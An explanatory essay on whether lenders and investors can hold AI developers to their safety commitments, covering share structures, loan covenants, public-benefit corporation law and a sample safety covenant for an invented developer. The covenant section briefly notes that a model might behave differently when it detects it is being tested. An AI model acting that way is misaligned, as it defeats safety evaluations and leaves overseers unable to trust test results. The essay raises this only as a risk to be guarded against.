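# Can lenders and investors with ownership stakes enforce safety commitments at AI developers?

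## How AI developers are financed and what they have promised about safety

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have published promises about how they will test a model for dangerous abilities and what they will do if a test goes badly. Keeping such a promise can be expensive. Suppose a developer's new model fails a safety test because it gives real help to someone planning an attack on a power grid, and the engineers want six months to fix it. Until then, the company pays for its staff and computers as before but earns nothing from the new model, while competitors release theirs. Its managers can hold the model back, or they can decide that the existing safeguards are good enough and release it right away.

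Those managers depend on the people who supply the money. A financier, meaning anyone who funds a company as a lender, an investor or both, might therefore be able to enforce safety promises by insisting on the six months. That depends on whether the rights that come with its shares or loan contract allow it to, and on whether it would want to when the delay may lower the value of what it owns. Some of the financiers are states or funds with state money behind them, whose interests may extend beyond profit. Governments have also lent to troubled companies before and ended up owning large parts of them, so there are past cases to examine.

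AI developers need a great deal of money and will continue to need it. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine. It had raised $122 billion in March. In November it returned to investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) lists a group from the United Arab Emirates among the buyers. Anthropic first sold shares to the public that month. It raised $81.3 billion from the sale and another $26 billion from a group of technology companies, and it has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all on computing, according to The Tech Portal.

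### Loans, shares and the forms in between

A small invented developer will do to explain the instruments. Call it Harrow. Its founders own all 100 of its shares.

Suppose Harrow, an AI developer, takes on debt by borrowing $10 million from a bank for five years at 8% interest. Harrow owes $800,000 in interest each year and the $10 million at the end, however well or badly its models sell. The bank has no vote in the company, but the loan contract may contain covenants, which are promises by Harrow such as keeping a minimum amount of cash. If Harrow breaks a covenant, the bank has a remedy, such as demanding early repayment.

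An investor then buys equity in Harrow, paying $20 million for 25 new shares. She now owns 25 of 125 shares, or 20%. She paid $800,000 per share, which values the whole company at $100 million. Harrow never has to pay her back. Her stake triples in value if the company does, but if the company fails, the bank is repaid first and she probably gets nothing.

Investors in young companies usually want better protection than that, so they ask for preferred stock, whose holders are paid before common shareholders. Suppose her 25 shares carry a right to the first $20 million of any sale, and a buyer pays $30 million for Harrow after it has repaid the bank. She gets $20 million and the founders divide the other $10 million, whereas with common shares she would get a fifth of the price, or $6 million. If the buyer pays $300 million, she gives up the preference and takes her 20%, which is $60 million.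 Preferred stock often brings other contractual rights, such as a board seat or a veto over a sale of the company, and these may matter more for a safety decision than being paid first.

A convertible note starts as a loan and can turn into shares on agreed terms. A second investor lends Harrow $8 million and may convert at $800,000 a share, which would give him 10 shares, a little over 7% of the company. If Harrow does badly, he can remain a creditor and ask for repayment. Amazon made much of its investment in Anthropic through such notes. Amazon holds 14.7% of Anthropic's stock since the public sale and would hold 23.8% if it converted every note, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*.

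Harrow's bank might also ask for a warrant, a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now. The warrant might let the bank buy five shares at $800,000 each at any time in the next ten years. If the price rises to $2 million a share in that time, the bank can pay $4 million for shares worth $10 million. If the price never rises above $800,000, the bank can let the warrant lapse and lose nothing. Warrants appeal to governments that rescue companies because they give taxpayers part of any recovery. The foundation that controls OpenAI also holds a warrant, which brings it significant additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

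Any of this money can arrive in tranches, parts that the financier pays only once the company has met stated conditions. Harrow's investor could pay $5 million now and $15 million later. The condition is usually commercial, such as a sales target, but the contract could also require that an outside tester has passed the model. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, paid its latest $30 billion for OpenAI shares in three equal parts, on the first day of April, July and October 2026, according to Sina's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). Instalments that fall due by date alone give an investor little leverage over the company, but it would have quite a lot until the last payment if the money depended on a passed safety test.

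### Ownership, votes and the board

Owning a fifth of an AI developer usually doesn't give an investor a fifth of the say. Owning shares gives a claim on profits and on the price in a sale. Voting is a separate right, and some shares carry ten votes while others carry none. The right to choose directors is also separate, and it matters most for the six-month delay because the board hires and fires the chief executive and can overrule a release. A company's charter can give each of these three rights to different people.

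SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which now contains his AI developer xAI, shows how much control one shareholder can keep. Musk held 85.1% of the votes before the company sold shares to the public in June 2026, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). His Class B shares carry ten votes each, and the public's Class A shares carry one. Class B holders, voting on their own, also elect 51% of the directors for as long as a single Class B share exists. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large shareholders, objected to this provision in a letter to the company (CII, 2026). Under it, Musk could hold less than half of all votes and still choose most of the board, provided he kept most of Class B. SpaceX states in its amended prospectus, the *S-1/A*, that his Class B shares let him elect a majority of the board and his combined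 votes let him elect the rest.

Google and Meta have an older form of the same arrangement, in which the founders hold shares that carry ten votes each. Both companies also pay for much of their AI work out of advertising profits, so outside financiers have less bargaining power.

The table shows the position in late 2026. The figure for Microsoft's share of OpenAI comes from Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), which reports that the share fell from about 27% a year earlier. The Long-Term Benefit Trust in the Anthropic row has five trustees, whom the company has tried to keep free of any financial interest in Anthropic, according to its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

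| Developer | Main sources of money | Who can win a shareholder vote | Who chooses the directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon (14.7%), Google (13.7%), public shareholders | The seven founders together, with 50.1% | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven |
| OpenAI | Microsoft (about 24%), SoftBank (about 13%), Amazon, Nvidia, UAE investors | No investor holds a majority of the shares | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints all of them |
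| SpaceX (xAI) | Public shareholders; Humain, a Saudi AI company that invested $3 billion in xAI | Elon Musk | Elon Musk |
| Google (Alphabet) | Its own profits, public shareholders, bondholders | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they vote together | Shareholders, so in practice the founders |
| Meta | Its own profits, public shareholders, bondholders | Founder Mark Zuckerberg | Shareholders, so in practice Zuckerberg |

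No outside financier chooses the board in any of the five rows. A financier that wants the six-month delay therefore has to get it through a contract, through persuasion, or by refusing to provide the next round of funding.

### What the developers have promised

A safety commitment is a developer's stated promise about testing, safeguards, release or pausing. Most of these promises appear in documents that the companies call safety frameworks, which twelve developers published after a 2024 AI summit in Seoul. A good framework uses an if-then rule. If a test shows that a model has reached a specified level of dangerous ability, the company must have safeguards of a specified strength in place, or pause development or release until it does. Such a rule leaves managers little to decide once a model fails the test.

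The actual safety frameworks are looser. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria that they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. As the researchers acknowledge, low scores are perhaps to be expected when a young industry is judged by criteria from older ones. They also graded only the documents, which may not match what the companies do in practice.

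The frameworks' wording matters more here than their scores. Most companies qualify major steps, such as a pause, with "may consider" or "as appropriate". The frameworks often leave unclear who makes the final decision or who can veto it. Several companies measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have already released, so one company's lapse can be used to justify another's. Under such a framework, a developer could release a model that had failed a test and claim, with some plausibility, that it had kept its commitments.

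Anthropic and OpenAI each made a newer promise in September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* for embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations who work inside a developer. Anthropic committed to the idea, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, as the news agency ANI reported that month in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. An embedded evaluator would presumably hear of a failed test early, while shareholders and regulators might not hear of it at all. But the evaluator could stop the release only if the company chose to grant that power.

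On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, September 2026).

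### Who can hold a developer to its word

For years, Anthropic had made the firmest-sounding safety promise of any AI developer. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, it pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that under the new version the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

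A serious argument for the change is that a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one, leaving the world no safer. But the new wording makes the promise less useful to anyone relying on it, because the company need not pause in a close race, when it feels the most pressure to release. The company was free to withdraw its pledge, whether or not the change was wise. Stelling and colleagues had already found other frameworks that grew weaker between versions without a clear justification. They note that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat when the company publishes no record of its reasons.

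The law gives regulators some power over developers' safety frameworks. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which obliges it to supply its framework to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what would count as a violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The fine also depends on the contents of the framework, which the company writes itself.

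People inside the companies have much more power to enforce safety commitments than outsiders do. OpenAI's safety and security committee can halt the release of a model, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public*, and the directors of any developer could order the six-month delay. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, borrows a three-part test of accountability: outsiders can observe the conduct, a competent body can demand an explanation, and that body can impose consequences. Rost compares six ways of governing AI and describes the leading developers' voluntary commitments as the weakest in design, but also as the mechanism actually in operation for the most capable systems. Rost acknowledges that these are one analyst's judgements, but it is hard to name an outside body that could today impose a consequence large enough to change the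 decision about the failed model.

A financier could in principle be that body. If Harrow's loan contract contained the promise to wait six months after a failed test, Harrow would need the bank's consent to remove the promise and could not do so just by publishing a new version of its policy.

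## What rights shares and loan contracts give over a safety decision

Suppose Harrow's new model has failed its safety test, and the managers intend to release it in three weeks instead of waiting six months. The investor with 20% of the shares and the bank that lent Harrow $10 million both prefer the delay. Their options depend on the rights in the contracts they signed when they invested or lent the money, and on whether they can use those rights within three weeks.

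### Votes and board seats

Shareholders don't vote on product releases. In Delaware, where Anthropic, OpenAI's for-profit company and many other American companies are incorporated, shareholders elect the board and the board runs the business. Shareholders also vote on a few very large changes. Delaware Code's *Sale, lease or exchange of assets; consideration; procedure*, for example, requires their approval before a company sells substantially all of its assets. Harrow still owns its model after releasing it, so a release doesn't require this vote.

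The investor would therefore have to persuade the directors or replace them. Directors are usually elected once a year, and the founders can outvote her with their 80%. An investor with a majority could move faster, because Delaware law lets majority holders replace directors by signing a written consent unless the charter forbids it. Some owners have an even more direct right to remove directors. OpenAI said the nonprofit that appoints its directors could also remove them at any time, according to Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose*. An owner with that right could threaten the whole board with removal within a day of hearing about the failed test.

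If Harrow's investor negotiated a board seat, her nominee may learn of the failure before any outsider and can press for a meeting before the release. But he has only one vote out of perhaps five. He also owes loyalty to Harrow and all its shareholders, so he can vote for the delay she wants only if he believes it is right for the company.

### Vetoes and information rights

A veto works much faster than an election. Investors with preferred stock often negotiate protective provisions, which list decisions the company may not take without their consent. These usually include selling the company, issuing shares that rank ahead of theirs and changing their rights. If Harrow's list also included "releasing a model that has failed the agreed test", the investor could stop the release by refusing consent. If managers went ahead anyway, a court could order them to stop. The US government has a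 veto of this kind through its golden share in U.S. Steel.

The standard lists protect the investor's money and don't mention safety. A veto would keep the model off the market, but it couldn't make Harrow spend the six months fixing it. The investor might also trade her consent for something else, such as a lower price in the next funding round.

Tallarita (2024), in *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose?*, argues that no contract, however long, can specify which chief executive to hire, when to fire her or how to balance business against social needs in a particular case. A company with too many fixed constraints also couldn't compete in a fast-moving field, and courts might not uphold them all. A veto over one measurable event is much narrower than such a set of constraints, but it leaves most safety judgements with the board, including whether to look for a danger that nobody thought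 of when the parties signed.

None of these rights helps a financier who doesn't know that the model failed. Investors commonly have a right to financial statements and budgets, but these wouldn't reveal a failed safety test. Section 366 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* chapter gives some further information to shareholders of a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The company must report to them at least every two years on its objectives, standards and progress in pursuing that purpose. With the release three weeks away, that report could come too late. The investor would need a contract that obliged Harrow to tell her about a failed test within days, and she would still need another right to act on the news.

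### From a broken covenant to a new contract

The bank may have more influence through its loan contract than the investor has. Most research on lenders' influence concerns financial covenants, such as a limit on debt relative to earnings, which lenders usually check every quarter. A borrower that exceeds the limit breaches the covenant, and the contract treats this as an event of default even if the borrower has made every payment on time. The lender may then cancel any part of the loan it hasn't yet paid out, demand immediate repayment of the rest and seize the collateral.

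When a borrower breaches a loan contract, lenders normally grant a waiver, which excuses the breach for a time, and ask for something in return. *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* (Nini, Smith and Sufi, 2009) describes how Digital Generation Systems, a US company, broke the limit on its debt on September 30, 2005. Its lenders granted a waiver on November 9. In exchange, they cut its credit line from $15 million to $4.5 million, raised the interest rate by a percentage point, halved the amount it could spend on equipment and buildings, and tightened the limits on dividends. The company was far from bankruptcy and had very strong cash flows the next year.

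To find out how often companies broke loan covenants, Nini and his co-authors searched the quarterly and annual reports of 8,945 American non-financial companies from 1997 to 2008. They looked for the word "covenant" near phrases such as "not in compliance" and found 4,412 new violations. Close to 40% of the companies had broken a covenant at some point. The assets of companies that did so grew by 10% in the year before the violation and shrank by 6% in the year after it.

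Chief executives were also more likely to lose their jobs after a covenant violation. About 1.5% were forced out each quarter before a violation, 3% in the quarter it happened, and nearly 4% in the next. Companies that break covenants are usually doing badly, so some of these chief executives would have lost their jobs anyway. Nini and colleagues therefore compared violators with companies whose finances looked similar but that hadn't broken a covenant, and the effect became smaller but didn't disappear. They couldn't observe what lenders said to boards in private, so their evidence for the lenders' influence is this comparison and the timing of the departures. In at least one known case, the doughnut chain Krispy Kreme replaced its chief executive with a turnaround specialist as part of its concessions to lenders.

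A bank that can help remove a chief executive could surely obtain a six-month delay, but lenders used this power to get their money back. After companies violated their loan contracts, they cut many jobs and sold or closed more of their sites, according to *Creditor Control Rights and Resource Allocation within Firms*. If Harrow ran so low on cash that a bank gained the same power over it, the bank might well want Harrow to start selling the new model sooner and shrink its safety team.

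Lenders also overlook most breaches. In *Lender Forbearance*, Bird, Ertan and colleagues (2020) used the accounts of 2,762 borrowers to work out when each had crossed a limit in its loan contract, and compared those just over the limit with those just under it. They estimate that lenders enforced about 11% of breaches, though the figure is uncertain because outsiders can't always reconstruct how a contract defines its ratios. Lenders enforced most often when credit was scarce, and less often when the borrower could easily get money elsewhere. Groups of lenders also enforced less often when their rules required more of them to agree. An AI developer that investors are eager to fund is therefore the sort of borrower whose breaches lenders tend to forgive.

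Covenants have also become looser. *Losing Control?* (Griffin, Nini and Smith, 2023) found that the share of US public companies reporting a violation fell by roughly 70% between 1997 and 2019. The average loan in 2019 had about half as many financial covenants as in 1997, and the limits they set were looser. Most of the fall was in violations by healthy companies that lenders waived without any important change to the loan. Lenders had decided to accept missing some troubled borrowers so that fewer sound ones would breach their covenants.

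### Loans whose interest rate moves with a target

Banks already write promises about conduct into loans on a very large scale. In a sustainability-linked loan, the interest rate falls if the borrower meets a target, such as cutting carbon emissions, or rises if it misses. The borrower can spend the money on anything. A safety-linked loan to Harrow could work the same way, with passing a test as the target.

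The results so far are discouraging. *ESG Lending* (Kim, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) studied these loans worldwide from 2016 to 2021, when lending linked to environmental and social goals grew from under $10 billion to over $700 billion a year. Borrowers' environmental and social scores did not improve after the loan compared with those of similar companies that had not taken one. In about 37% of the loans, the targets or their link to the interest rate were kept from the public, and those borrowers' scores got significantly worse. Borrowers who published their terms had good records to begin with and kept them.

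The borrowers paid up to 0.18 percentage points more than for ordinary loans, mostly in fees, so they seem to have been paying for a label. Many of the loans were credit lines, on which a company pays interest only when it draws the money, so raising the interest rate doesn't penalize a company that hasn't drawn any. Borrowers with hidden terms drew less than comparable companies.

Auzepy, Bannier and Martin (2023), in *Are sustainability-linked loans designed to effectively incentivize corporate sustainability?*, examined how such loans were drafted in the European Union and the United States. Only 15% had a clear benchmark for the target, 40% explicitly raised the interest rate if the borrower missed it, and half required an outside check at least once a year. They also found no significant change in borrowers' performance. Du, Harford and Shin (2023), in *Who Benefits from Sustainability-linked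 Loans?*, found no improvement either, though the banks that made the loans attracted more deposits afterwards. However, Kim and colleagues mention a study of European borrowers that did find gains. New sustainability-linked lending fell significantly in 2023 as investors came to doubt the targets, according to *Assessing the Potential of AI for Spatially Sensitive Nature-Related Financial Risks* (2024).

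Better drafting would help, but the penalty also has to be large enough to deter an early release. If Harrow's rate rose by 0.1 percentage points after an early release, the company would owe the bank an extra $10,000 a year. If the model earned $1 million a month, releasing it six months early would bring in $6 million.

### Withheld money and the sale of a stake

A lender or investor who pays in installments can withhold the next payment if the developer doesn't meet a condition, without needing a vote or going to court. For example, if an investor's remaining $15 million depends on a model passing a safety test and the model fails, the investor doesn't have to pay it. SoftBank did something similar in 2025, when it made part of its investment in OpenAI depend on a corporate restructuring.

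How quickly this works depends on how much cash Harrow has. If it has enough for two months, the managers will take the missing $15 million very seriously, but if it has enough for two years, or another investor is ready to provide the money, they can release the model and replace her. Withholding the money also hurts her, because she already owns shares in the company she is depriving of cash. After she makes the last payment, she can only refuse to join the next funding round.

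Selling the stake is a weaker way to enforce a safety commitment, because Harrow received the money when it issued the shares and doesn't have to return any of it when they change hands. The buyer may also care less about safety than the seller did. A large sale can push down the share price, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money and annoys employees who are paid in stock, but one investor seldom sells enough to keep the price down for long. Owners of a private company often need its permission to sell, and existing owners typically have to wait months after a company's first public sale of shares before they can sell theirs.

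### Suing the directors of a public benefit corporation

If Harrow is a PBC, the investor may also be able to sue. Section 365 of the Delaware Code requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. People who would lose electricity in an attack on the grid count as materially affected, but only shareholders can sue to enforce this requirement, and they must have the minimum holding set by section 367.

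At a private company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares. Harrow has 125 shares, so three are enough, and the investor has 25. At OpenAI's valuation of $1.25 trillion, 2% is worth about $25 billion, a stake only a handful of investors could assemble. At a company listed on a national exchange, the shareholders need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Anthropic has sold shares to the public, so a group with $2 million of its stock could meet the requirement.

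The section counts outstanding shares without distinguishing between voting and non-voting ones, so on a plain reading both count. Warrants and convertible notes don't count until the holder turns them into shares, so Harrow's bank could not sue under this section. The version in Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) allowed shareholders above the threshold to bring a derivative suit, which is a claim on the company's behalf. Lawmakers have since barred everyone below the threshold from bringing any type of suit over the balance, so they can no longer avoid the threshold by bringing a different kind of claim.

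Winning the suit is harder than bringing it. Directors meet the duty if they were informed, had no personal conflict and made a choice that at least some person of sound judgement could approve. If Harrow's directors read the test report, heard that a competitor would release a similar model the next month and decided to go ahead, a judge would probably accept their decision, even if she thought it foolish. The investor's chances would be much better if the board had never looked at the test result, because its decision would not have been informed.

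Section 367 doesn't list what a court may order. A court could forbid the release until the board has weighed the risk properly, and the Delaware Court of Chancery can hear an urgent request within weeks. Damages are unlikely. Under the statute, unless the charter says otherwise, directors without a conflict of interest don't act disloyally or in bad faith just because they struck the wrong balance, and Delaware companies can shield their directors from paying damages for lesser failings. *AI Governance*, an analysis by the venture capital firm Variant, describes an order to change course as the only remedy and reports that no court has held a company to its public-benefit mission in the fifteen years since the first PBC statute.

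A suit can also end for reasons unrelated to safety. If another company buys Harrow and pays in its own shares, the investor no longer owns Harrow stock and so loses the right to continue a derivative claim. A Delaware court opinion applies this rule.

Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that the PBC form gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate". That flexibility protects directors who choose the six-month delay from shareholders who wanted the revenue, but it does much less for a shareholder who wants the delay when the directors don't. Joo (2026), in *Can Entity Law Cure Corporate Social Irresponsibility?*, reaches a similar conclusion about benefit-corporation statutes generally, agreeing with the law professor Michael Dorff that they are better at reinforcing good intentions than at enforcing them.

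### A model safety covenant

A loan contract can be more precise than a duty to balance. Harrow and its bank might agree on these four clauses:

1. Before anyone outside Harrow, or more than 50 of its staff, may use a new model, the Tester will try the release version on 100 simulated attacks on a power grid that Harrow has not seen. The model fails if it completes 20 or more.
2. Harrow and the bank choose the Tester together, and neither may dismiss it alone. Harrow pays its fees for the whole loan in advance. The Tester reports to both within two days and publishes the result within ten.
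3. If a model fails, Harrow will not release it, or any model built from it, for six months, and after that only once it has passed on new tasks. Harrow may not repay the loan early during this period.
4. If Harrow breaks clause 1 or 3, its interest rate rises at once from 8% to 12%. If the model is still available after ten days, Harrow loses a $2 million deposit. After thirty days the bank may demand the whole loan. The first two steps happen automatically unless the bank publishes a waiver with its reasons.

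Harrow's managers could try to get around these terms. They could train the model on the test, so the Tester uses tasks they haven't seen. They could retry every week until the model passed by chance, so the wait lasts six months regardless. They could release the same model under a new name, or keep it in the office and let the whole staff use it, and the clauses cover both. A harder problem is a model that performs worse in the test than in use. If this is because the company handed over a weakened copy, the Tester can compare that copy with the released version. If it is because the model behaves differently when it detects a test, nobody has a reliable remedy.

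The threshold of twenty completed attacks is clear, so nobody has to argue about whether the model gives "significant" help. But a hundred tasks are a small sample. If the tasks are independent, a model that would complete 18% of them in the long run has about a one-in-three chance of failing the test, and one that would complete 22% has more than a one-in-four chance of passing. More tasks would reduce both errors. Moving the threshold reduces one and increases the other, which is the same choice that Griffin and colleagues describe for financial covenants. Harrow loses six months to each false alarm, so it would push for a higher threshold. The test also covers only power grids, so a model that gave real help with a biological weapon could still pass.

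The most serious difficulty is that a borrower with plenty of cash could pay the higher interest, give up the deposit and release the model anyway. The harshest remedy in the contract is a demand for $10 million, which is about 80 minutes of Anthropic's revenue. Larger penalties may be unenforceable, because American judges generally reject a charge far out of proportion to the harm that the other party could expect from the breach, and an unsafe release might do terrible harm to the public without costing the bank anything. The covenant therefore works best on a company that needs the loan and can't easily replace it. To constrain the largest developers, the bank would have to lend tens of billions of dollars or apply the condition to money they hadn't yet received.

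A poor borrower poses the opposite problem. If Harrow has already spent the $10 million, a demand for all of it could bankrupt the company, and the bank might recover only part of the loan. Harrow's managers know this and expect a waiver. The early steps are therefore small enough for the bank to tolerate, and they take effect without the bank having to decide anything. Making them automatic matters most when several banks share a loan. Bird and colleagues found less enforcement where more lenders had to agree to it, but under clause 4 the lenders have to agree to excuse a breach. Because waivers are published, a bank that forgives Harrow has to defend its decision in public.

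### The legal risks of taking control

A financier who finds these rights too weak might try to take control of the company, but a controller may not use its position to enrich itself at the other shareholders' expense. Delaware treats a shareholder as a controller if it holds a majority of the votes or, since 2025, if it holds at least a third of the votes and has power over management equivalent to a majority owner's.

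If the investor owned 60% of Harrow and forced the six-month delay while she also owned a competitor, the other shareholders could sue, and she might have to prove that the delay was fair to them. She would have a stronger defense if she had no competing interest and had acted to keep Harrow from being blamed for a blackout. Governments face such suits too, as when a large shareholder of the insurer AIG sued the United States over the terms of the company's rescue.

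A bank that lends to Harrow may refuse a waiver, or explain what would persuade it to grant one. But if the bank starts choosing Harrow's managers or setting its release dates, a court may decide that the bank is running the company and make it pay for the harm that follows. In a bankruptcy, a judge can also move the bank's claim behind those of other creditors. Nini and colleagues note that lenders therefore tend to offer advice behind the scenes and reward borrowers who take it with a waiver. The model covenant keeps the bank from taking control because Harrow still makes the decision, at a price fixed in advance.

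Knowing about the failed test creates a further risk if Harrow's shares trade publicly. The news would probably move the share price, and US law restricts trading by people who hold such information in confidence. Until the market found out, the bank couldn't exercise its warrant and sell the shares, or tip off a friendly fund. The same would apply to the investor with a board seat, so the right to early warning would prevent both from selling when they might most want to. Under the model covenant, the restriction would last at most ten days, until the Tester published the result.

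## When a financier gains from enforcing safety and when it loses

So far Harrow's bank and its investor have both wanted the six-month delay. They could easily disagree, because a lender and a shareholder gain and lose from different outcomes. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) gives the classic account of this conflict, which can arise even when nobody outside the company is harmed.

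### Lenders, shareholders and a risky plan

Suppose Harrow owes its lenders $50 million next year and can follow one of two plans. The safe plan will certainly leave it with $100 million. The risky plan has a 60% chance of leaving it with $160 million and a 40% chance of leaving it with nothing. The table shows each side's expected payoff in millions of dollars.

| | Safe plan | Risky plan |
|---|---|---|
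| Lenders | 50 | 0.6 × 50 = 30 |
| Shareholders | 50 | 0.6 × 110 = 66 |
| Total | 100 | 96 |

The risky plan is worth less in total, but the shareholders gain $16 million by choosing it while the lenders lose $20 million. If the plan works, the lenders get the same $50 million as before and the shareholders keep all of the extra value. If it fails, both groups lose everything.

Some financiers hold both debt and shares. One with 20% of the debt expects to lose $4 million on that debt under the risky plan, but to gain $160,000 for each 1% of the shares it owns. It therefore prefers the risky plan if it owns more than 25% of the shares. With 20% of both, it would still choose the safe plan, because it would receive a fifth of the total value, which is higher under that plan. A lender that takes shares as part of a rescue may therefore start out cautious and become less so as its ownership grows.

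A convertible note reduces the conflict. Suppose the lenders may turn their $50 million loan into half of Harrow's shares. The safe plan gives them $50 million whether or not they convert. If the risky plan works, they convert and take half of $160 million, so they expect $48 million from it. The other shareholders now also expect $48 million from the risky plan and $50 million from the safe one. Both sides prefer the safe plan, but only by $2 million, so neither would fight hard for it.

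If lenders expect Harrow to choose the risky plan, they will lend only about $30 million against a promise to repay $50 million, ignoring interest, so the founders pay for the risk in advance. Jensen and Meckling give this as a reason why borrowers themselves propose covenants. Economists have since disagreed about who bears the cost, and *On Defining the Agency Costs of Debt* describes models in which lenders bear some or all of it.

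Lenders often favor safety when a release could ruin the company. But if Harrow is short of cash, its bank takes a bigger risk by waiting six months than by backing the release.

### Harm that falls outside the company

Most of the damage from an unsafe release may fall on people with no stake in the developer. Suppose Harrow has grown to the size of OpenAI, and an early release would earn it $20 billion. The release also carries a 1% chance of a disaster, such as a long blackout across several states, that would cost Harrow $1 trillion and everyone else $5 trillion. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

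On average, the disaster costs Harrow $10 billion and outsiders $50 billion. Harrow therefore gains $10 billion on average by releasing early, while Harrow and the outsiders together lose $40 billion. An investor with 10% of the shares expects to gain $1 billion. She would expect to lose money only if she also bore more than 2% of the outsiders' loss, since 2% of $50 billion is $1 billion. Normally she bears almost none of it, because shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares. Once the disaster has wiped out Harrow, the victims have nobody left to collect from.

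More generally, a financier gains from enforcing the delay when

*p*(*sL* + *bH*) > *sG* + *k* + *c*

where

- *p* is the amount by which the delay lowers the chance of disaster (here 1%)
- *s* is the financier's share of the company (10%)
- *L* is the loss inside the company (1,000)
- *b* is the share of the outside harm that the financier bears
- *H* is the outside harm (5,000)
- *G* is what the company earns by releasing early (20)
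- *k* is anything else the financier earns from the release, such as profit on computing it sells to the company
- *c* is what enforcement costs the financier, in staff, lawyers and goodwill.

If *b*, *k* and *c* are all zero, *s* cancels out. An investor with 90% of Harrow then wants the same thing as one with 10%, though her larger stake gives her more reason to act on it. Both want the delay only if they put the chance of disaster above 2% (20 divided by 1,000). For everyone together, the delay is worthwhile above about 0.33% (20 divided by 6,000). If the chance is between those two figures, owners will not want a delay that is worthwhile for everyone together, even if they and the public agree on the facts.

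The definition of *p* also matters. If a competitor will release a similar model next month, Harrow's delay may save Harrow from blame but do little to prevent a blackout. A financier could then pay for the delay and still suffer its share of the harm.

### Venture funds, suppliers and states

A venture fund has to sell its stakes within several years to pay its own investors. Between 2011 and 2023, American start-ups took about five to eight years on average to go from their first venture investment to a public share sale, according to PitchBook data in Weiss (2026), *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*. If half of Harrow's 1% risk falls after the fund sells and the buyers don't notice it, the fund counts an expected loss of 5 inside the company instead of 10. The fund also owns little else that a blackout would damage. The law professor Jennifer Fan writes in Loyola Law School's *Governing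 the Wild West of AI* that investors new to start-ups have exercised less oversight and that the hope of funding the next trillion-dollar company creates intense pressure to be first.

A fund that is about to sell its stake does have one selfish reason to care about safety, because a scandal in the next few months could wreck the sale. But it may lack the bargaining power to insist on safety measures. The law firm Goodwin's *When Everyone Wants In* (2026) reports that terms at the most sought-after AI companies increasingly favour founders over investors.

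A strategic investor, one that is also the company's supplier, customer or competitor, has a *k* that a venture fund lacks. Suppose the owner of 10% of Harrow also rents it computers and makes $1 billion from the extra use that an early release brings. It then gains $2 billion from the release instead of $1 billion, so it prefers the delay only if it bears more than 4% of the outside harm. Amazon and Google are in this position at Anthropic. Weiss notes that large technology companies often invest to sell cloud computing or to get early access to a start-up's technology. Limiting their profit on the shares would do little to change those incentives.

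Such an investor may also have more to lose than a venture fund. A cloud company loses sales if its customers lose power for a month, and regulators may ask why it supplied the computers for a model that had failed its test. If it stopped supplying them, it would also quickly learn whether Harrow could find other computers. So a supplier may have a strong means of enforcing safety but a weaker motive to use it.

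States bear far more of the outside harm than any private investor. If the blackout strikes a country's own people, its government passes the 2% threshold easily, even with a tenth of Harrow's shares. A state fund with the same stake has much less reason for caution if the blackout is on another continent. But governments also want tax revenue, returns on public money and a lead over rival countries, all of which make the early release more attractive. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that governments regulate AI companies that they also depend on, sometimes for investments and taxes. Japan's government has a similar conflict over TEPCO, a nuclear operator that it controls and that earns revenue from its reactors. The officials who manage a state's shares may answer only for the returns, and the fund then behaves as if *b* were zero.

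### Investors that own a little of everything

A diversified owner, such as a large pension fund, holds small stakes in Harrow and most other large companies. A blackout would hit the factories, shops and hospitals in its portfolio, so in theory the owner should want to restrain a company that endangers the others.

Early release earns Harrow an expected 10 and costs outsiders 50. If the fund owns the same percentage of Harrow and of the other companies, it prefers the delay when more than a fifth of the outside harm falls on companies it owns, whatever that percentage is. If part of the 20 that Harrow earns comes from sales taken from competitors the fund also owns, the delay costs the fund even less.

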